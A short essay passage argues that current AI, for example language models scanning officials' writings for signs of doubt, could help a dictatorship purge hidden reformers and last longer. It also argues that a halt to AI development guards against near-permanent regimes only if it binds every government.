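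That view is less secure now than it was in 2008, because existing AI could also help find secret sceptics at the top. A language model could read everything an official had written for years and flag signs of doubt. It would make many mistakes. Treaty inspectors couldn't tolerate hundreds of false accusations, but a tyrant might. Caplan observes that Mao could have made his system more likely to survive by killing every suspected reformer, including Deng.

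Existing AI might therefore help a regime survive several more changes of leader and perhaps last for centuries. It is much less likely to bring the regime's yearly chance of ending close to zero, because people would still have to run the regime and could still turn against it. A halt to AI development protects against a near-permanent regime only while it binds everyone, including the governments that enforce it.
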